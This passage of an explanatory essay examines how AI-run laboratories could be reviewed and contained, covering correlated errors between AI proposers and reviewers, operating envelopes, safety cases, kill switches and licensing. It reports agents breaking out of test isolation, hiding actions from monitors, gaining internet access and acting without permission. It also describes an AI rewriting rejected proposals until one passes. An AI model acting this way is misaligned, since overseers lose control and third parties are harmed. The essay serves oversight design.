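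A filter that caught 21 per cent of dangerous proposals would miss about eight of the ten in the screening example. A larger share of its alarms would also be false than the 6.1 per cent figure suggests, because every paper in the test contained an error, while only one in 100,000 of the proposals is dangerous. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the apparent false alarms in the test may also have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

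Testers who want more cases can plant errors themselves. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took peer-reviewed papers and used language models to insert errors that would invalidate a main claim, producing 713 test cases. They asked five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to identify and locate the errors. Testers know the right answer when they plant the error, but a model may more easily spot mistakes invented by another model than mistakes made by a physicist.

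*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also ranks errors by severity. Its software maps the claims in each paper and how they connect, then uses the map to plant errors and estimate how much damage each would do. Safety reviewers need to tell serious errors from minor ones. The RHIC panel left out a factor for gold, but this mattered far less than its misreading of its own safety margin. *Beyond Imitation* also criticises earlier tests for using prompts designed to extract errors, which measure a model's raw ability but not how well a complete review system works.

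Mathematics should be the easiest subject to check. Software can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language, but most research papers are not in that form. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on ordinary mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Each checker read a whole paper and listed suspected errors in the proof. Even with the results of eight runs combined, the checkers missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors and reported several problems per paper that matched none of them.

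Repeating the check helped less than one might hope. If eight independent runs each had an even chance of catching an error, all eight would miss it only once in 256 cases. Either a single run catches very few errors, or the runs tend to miss the same ones.

Better checkers of this kind would help with only part of a physics safety argument. Even a perfect checker would catch only errors in the calculation, not in the theory or model, because a proof takes those as given.

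### When proposer and reviewer share blind spots

An AI reviewer is most useful when it notices what the proposing system overlooked, but it may overlook the same things, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The result hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

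With an average correlation of 0.77, adding more models improves accuracy little. If all the forecasters are equally good and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of *k* forecasts is as accurate as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models can be equivalent to more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

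The same arithmetic applies to a safety review. Suppose the proposing system and the reviewer each miss 1 per cent of hazards. If the proposing system misses a hazard, the chance that the reviewer misses it too is 0.01 + 0.99 × *r*, where *r* is now the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Hazards that both miss, per 10,000 | Share of the proposer's missed hazards that the reviewer catches |
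|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.2, as among people | 21 | 79% |
| 0.77, as among the three models | 77 | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | None |

In the screening example, if the proposing system withholds every proposal it recognises as dangerous, the ten dangerous proposals that remain are the ones it failed to recognise. A filter that catches 99 per cent of hazards in general, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.77 with the proposer's, would miss an average of 7.7 of the ten, rather than the 0.1 expected if its misses were independent of the proposer's. Forecasting errors are not the same as missed hazards, so the true figure could be much better or worse. But a test on ordinary hazards couldn't reveal the problem, because the filter would still catch 99 per cent of them.

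Models' errors may also become more correlated as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and changing the model architecture may not be enough to reverse it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among those that shared a developer or architecture.

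A reviewer from a different developer should therefore help somewhat, but a human specialist or a fixed limit on energy or quantity is more likely to fail in different ways from the proposing system. Whoever chooses the reviewer should also test it on hazards that the proposing system has missed. People can collect these by checking a sample of the system's proposals themselves.

An AI system can get a dangerous proposal past even an independent reviewer by rewriting it after each rejection. Suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance of passing, independent of the others. The probability that at least one of 100 versions passes is then 63 per cent. A review system therefore has to identify rewritten proposals for the same experiment and show the reviewer why earlier versions failed.

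## Approving a laboratory or an AI system instead of each experiment

Once a reviewer has approved a laboratory, nobody has to read every proposal. The approval sets an operating envelope, which is a set of limits on such things as energy, materials, quantities and network access, and any experiment within those limits can go ahead. An AI system gains nothing by rewriting a rejected proposal a hundred times if every version is limited to the same ten grams of powder. Unlike a physics argument that covers a whole class of colliders, an envelope doesn't need a natural precedent, because it can work by keeping every possible accident small.

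### What a safety case contains

Engineers justify an operating envelope with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case covers only a stated use in a stated setting, so one written for robots that mix battery powders wouldn't cover the same robots handling bacteria.

The main parts of a safety case are a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the assumptions behind the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed AI safety case for presenting evidence for a claim without an argument connecting them. A hundred runs without a fire, for example, are good evidence of safety only if there is a reason to expect the next run to resemble them.

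People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could have the same problem, because most of them justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, rely heavily on their design choices, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of their case.

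### A safety case for an automated laboratory

Suppose a company wants an AI system to design and run experiments on battery materials in a robotic laboratory. The table outlines a safety case for this plan and shows the corresponding parts of the LHC's review. The limits in the safety case are invented.

| Part | Automated laboratory | LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No run can seriously injure anyone outside the building | No collision can destroy the Earth |
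| Envelope | 10 grams of listed powders per run, a furnace limited to 1,200°C, no living material, no outside network | At most 14 TeV per proton collision, listed nuclei, a planned number of collisions |
| Argument | The chamber can contain the worst explosion, and the powders can't form enough poison to matter outside | Nature has made equivalent collisions, and dense stars have survived them |
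| Evidence | Blast tests, toxicity data, inspections of the equipment | Cosmic-ray measurements, ages of white dwarfs |
| Main assumptions | Cartridges contain what their labels say, and samples stay in the building | Astronomers have the stars' ages and magnetic fields right |

The explosion argument is a worst-case calculation like the one at Los Alamos:

1. The robot can reach only one sealed cartridge, which holds 10 grams.
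2. A gram of hydrogen releases about 142,000 joules when it burns, more than a gram of any other fuel burning in air. The calculation assumes that the powder releases as much.
3. Ten grams would then release 1.42 million joules, the same as 0.34 kilograms of TNT.
4. The chamber has withstood a test with 1 kilogram of TNT, so the safety margin is about 3.

Even thermite, a fiercely burning mixture of aluminium and iron oxide, releases only about 4,000 joules per gram, which would make the margin about 100.

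The laboratory needs other controls besides a limit on each run. At the pace the A-Lab reported, it would make almost 9 kilograms of material a year, so a technician has to remove each sample before loading the next cartridge. Samples also need a separate review before they leave the building. Without one, the envelope would have allowed chlorofluorocarbons, which were harmless in Midgley's laboratory.

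An envelope works only if its limits exclude the hazard and something physical enforces them. The AI system also has to keep to any limit that is not physically enforced. A limit on quantity can exclude an explosion fairly easily, because energy grows with quantity. It would hardly help with a virus that spreads between people, because even ten grams would be a disaster. A laboratory that handled such a virus would need limits on what can get out.

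The company could enforce the 10-gram limit by putting it in the AI system's instructions, which works only if the system follows them. It could program the dispenser to refuse larger amounts, which works until the system changes the program or finds a flaw in it. Or it could use a cartridge that holds no more than 10 grams, which works whatever the system does, provided nobody persuades the technician to load a second one.

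A collider's maximum energy is a physical limit of this kind. A ring's maximum proton energy in GeV is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in metres. The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and its bending radius is about 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 GeV, or 7 TeV. Operators couldn't double that energy from the control room, because the magnets couldn't keep the protons in the ring. A planned number of collisions isn't a physical limit, and RHIC probably exceeded the number planned for it.

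### How AI companies use safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) wanted safety documents that drew on liability rules for nuclear energy and aviation software, because outsiders otherwise struggle to verify a developer's claims. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic already planned to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explaining how the company had made those risks acceptable.

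In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to models still in training. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

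According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers penalise models that cheat on tasks, use frontier models to look for gaps in their own containment, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pause a run when a monitor raises a serious alarm. The guidelines don't cover models already in use, inside or outside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought that fully carrying them out would be a huge improvement.

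By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every job on its research computers that used AI agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a central system called Control Room enforces this requirement. The computers that run the models keep checking with Control Room that the job may continue, and if Control Room itself fails, the models stop producing output. OpenAI put this check outside the code for individual jobs because researchers change that code too often for it to hold critical protections.

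The model can continue for at most 35 seconds after an order to stop a job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent results on how well the system performs, and that the rest of the job may keep running without the model. In a physical laboratory, the rest of the job could include a hot furnace or a moving robot arm, so the equipment would need its own stop switch.

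OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on them to behave as intended.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to test four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

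- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims aren't independent, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding none in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz objects that the assessors don't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI also still makes the final decision, much as CERN decided for itself which evaluations the LHC needed.

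It's also unclear what number a safety case for an AI model could use in place of a collider's energy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a capability threshold. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A TeV is the same amount of energy at every laboratory, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

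### The Compton constant

In May 2025, Max Tegmark, who with Bostrom had corrected the vacuum-decay argument, called on AI companies to calculate their risks as physicists had before the Trinity test. He told *The Guardian* that they should estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI system, and give a percentage instead of just saying they felt confident. The name refers to the three-in-a-million threshold that Compton supposedly set.

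Tegmark and three MIT students, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, had tried a partial calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker AI system that supervises and a stronger one that tries to evade it. They gave each side a skill rating, like a chess player's, based on four different games between language models. They calculated how often the best chain of supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger system, would succeed. With a gap of 400 points between the weakest and strongest systems, the calculated success rate was 52 per cent in a debating game and 9 per cent in a war game. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90 per cent.

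The main objection is that no theory of AI behaviour provides a safety margin like the one nuclear physics did. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate their worst case from known properties of nuclei, but nobody can calculate a similar limit on how hard an AI system will try to escape or how many flaws it will find. In Tegmark's own paper, the choice of game alone changes the chance of failure from 48 to 91 per cent, and nobody knows which game, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligent system.

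A rough estimate of the risk could still be a good reason to stop. An estimate of ninety per cent is 300,000 times Compton's threshold of three in a million, so the true risk could be far lower and still be unacceptable. Showing that the risk is low enough to proceed is much harder. To show by testing alone that it is below the threshold, a company would need about a million independent trials without a loss of control, each resembling the real situation.

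### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly failed to keep to the limits their developers had set. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for long periods, that acted outside its instructions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. Its earlier tests had not revealed the behaviour, and it concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Some of the model's steps looked acceptable individually although the whole sequence was not, as can happen when a dangerous project is split into routine proposals.

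The most serious known case came in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

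The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because the model would go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

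These reports don't show how often agents exceed their limits, and OpenAI says its published cases are not evidence of that, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", but OpenAI can contest this accusation. The agents in the Hugging Face case were running with reduced safeguards, so models in ordinary use may behave better.

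Even a low rate matters in a laboratory that runs constantly. If an AI system tried to exceed a limit in one run in 1,000, then at 900 runs a year it would make about one attempt a year. It would leave the envelope about once a year if only an instruction prevented it, but about once in 11,000 years if it faced a mechanical lock that failed once in 10,000 attempts. The estimate for the lock assumes that it fails at random. An agent that keeps searching for a flaw in a barrier may succeed much more often, and the agents in these incidents got past software barriers as well as instructions.

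An envelope that depends on the system's cooperation is therefore a prediction about its behaviour, not a physical limit. A reviewer should assume that the system may do anything its equipment, supplies and connections allow. Limits on network access are among the most important, because a system with an open internet connection could ask another laboratory to make a kilogram of a substance even if its own laboratory can make only 10 grams at a time.

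### Licences for reactors and laboratories

Nuclear engineers have built reactors whose safety doesn't depend on their operators' cooperation. In 1956 Edward Teller led a group working on a small research reactor later named TRIGA. Freeman Dyson, who was in the group, recalled in his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that they wanted the laws of nature to guarantee its safety, even if somebody disabled the controls. The fuel becomes less reactive as it heats up, so a surge of power quickly dies out by itself.

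Regulators can license a reactor and then let its operators choose many of the experiments, within limits. The licences of several American research reactors forbid irradiating more than 25 milligrams of explosives. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, operators can also run tests that their safety report doesn't describe. They need the regulator's approval first only if the test would change the technical limits in the licence or meet any of eight criteria, one of which is that it could cause a type of accident the report never evaluated. That criterion would suit an AI-run laboratory because unfamiliar experiments would go back to the regulator for review.

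Someone still has to recognise when an experiment is unfamiliar. The planners of the test that led to the 1986 Chernobyl accident treated it as an electrical test with little bearing on the reactor's safety, and the operators switched off safety systems to run it.

The four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs combine equipment, building design and working practices. In the United States they are mainly guidance, although funders can make them binding. A US laboratory must register to handle pathogens on a federal list, and some experiments with them still need separate approval. British law on genetically modified microorganisms is closer to an operating envelope. A laboratory notifies the regulator of its premises once and can then do the lowest-risk work without reporting each experiment, but it needs consent for the most dangerous work. Many of the precautions depend on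 trained people following procedures, so a company that replaced those people with an AI system and robots would need to make the safety case again.

These rules apply whether a person or an AI system chose the experiment. As of late 2026, no rule in force appears to license a facility specifically for AI-run research. California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act regulate models and their developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade oversight.

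The closest American guidance is voluntary. In October, three federal agencies published ten practices for training and testing advanced AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should set boundaries for each agent, give it only the access its task requires, and start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm that containment works before agents resume. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body by early 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a reactor's licence, but neither the guidance nor the planned body would give a regulator the power to suspend an AI-run laboratory that had left its operating envelope.
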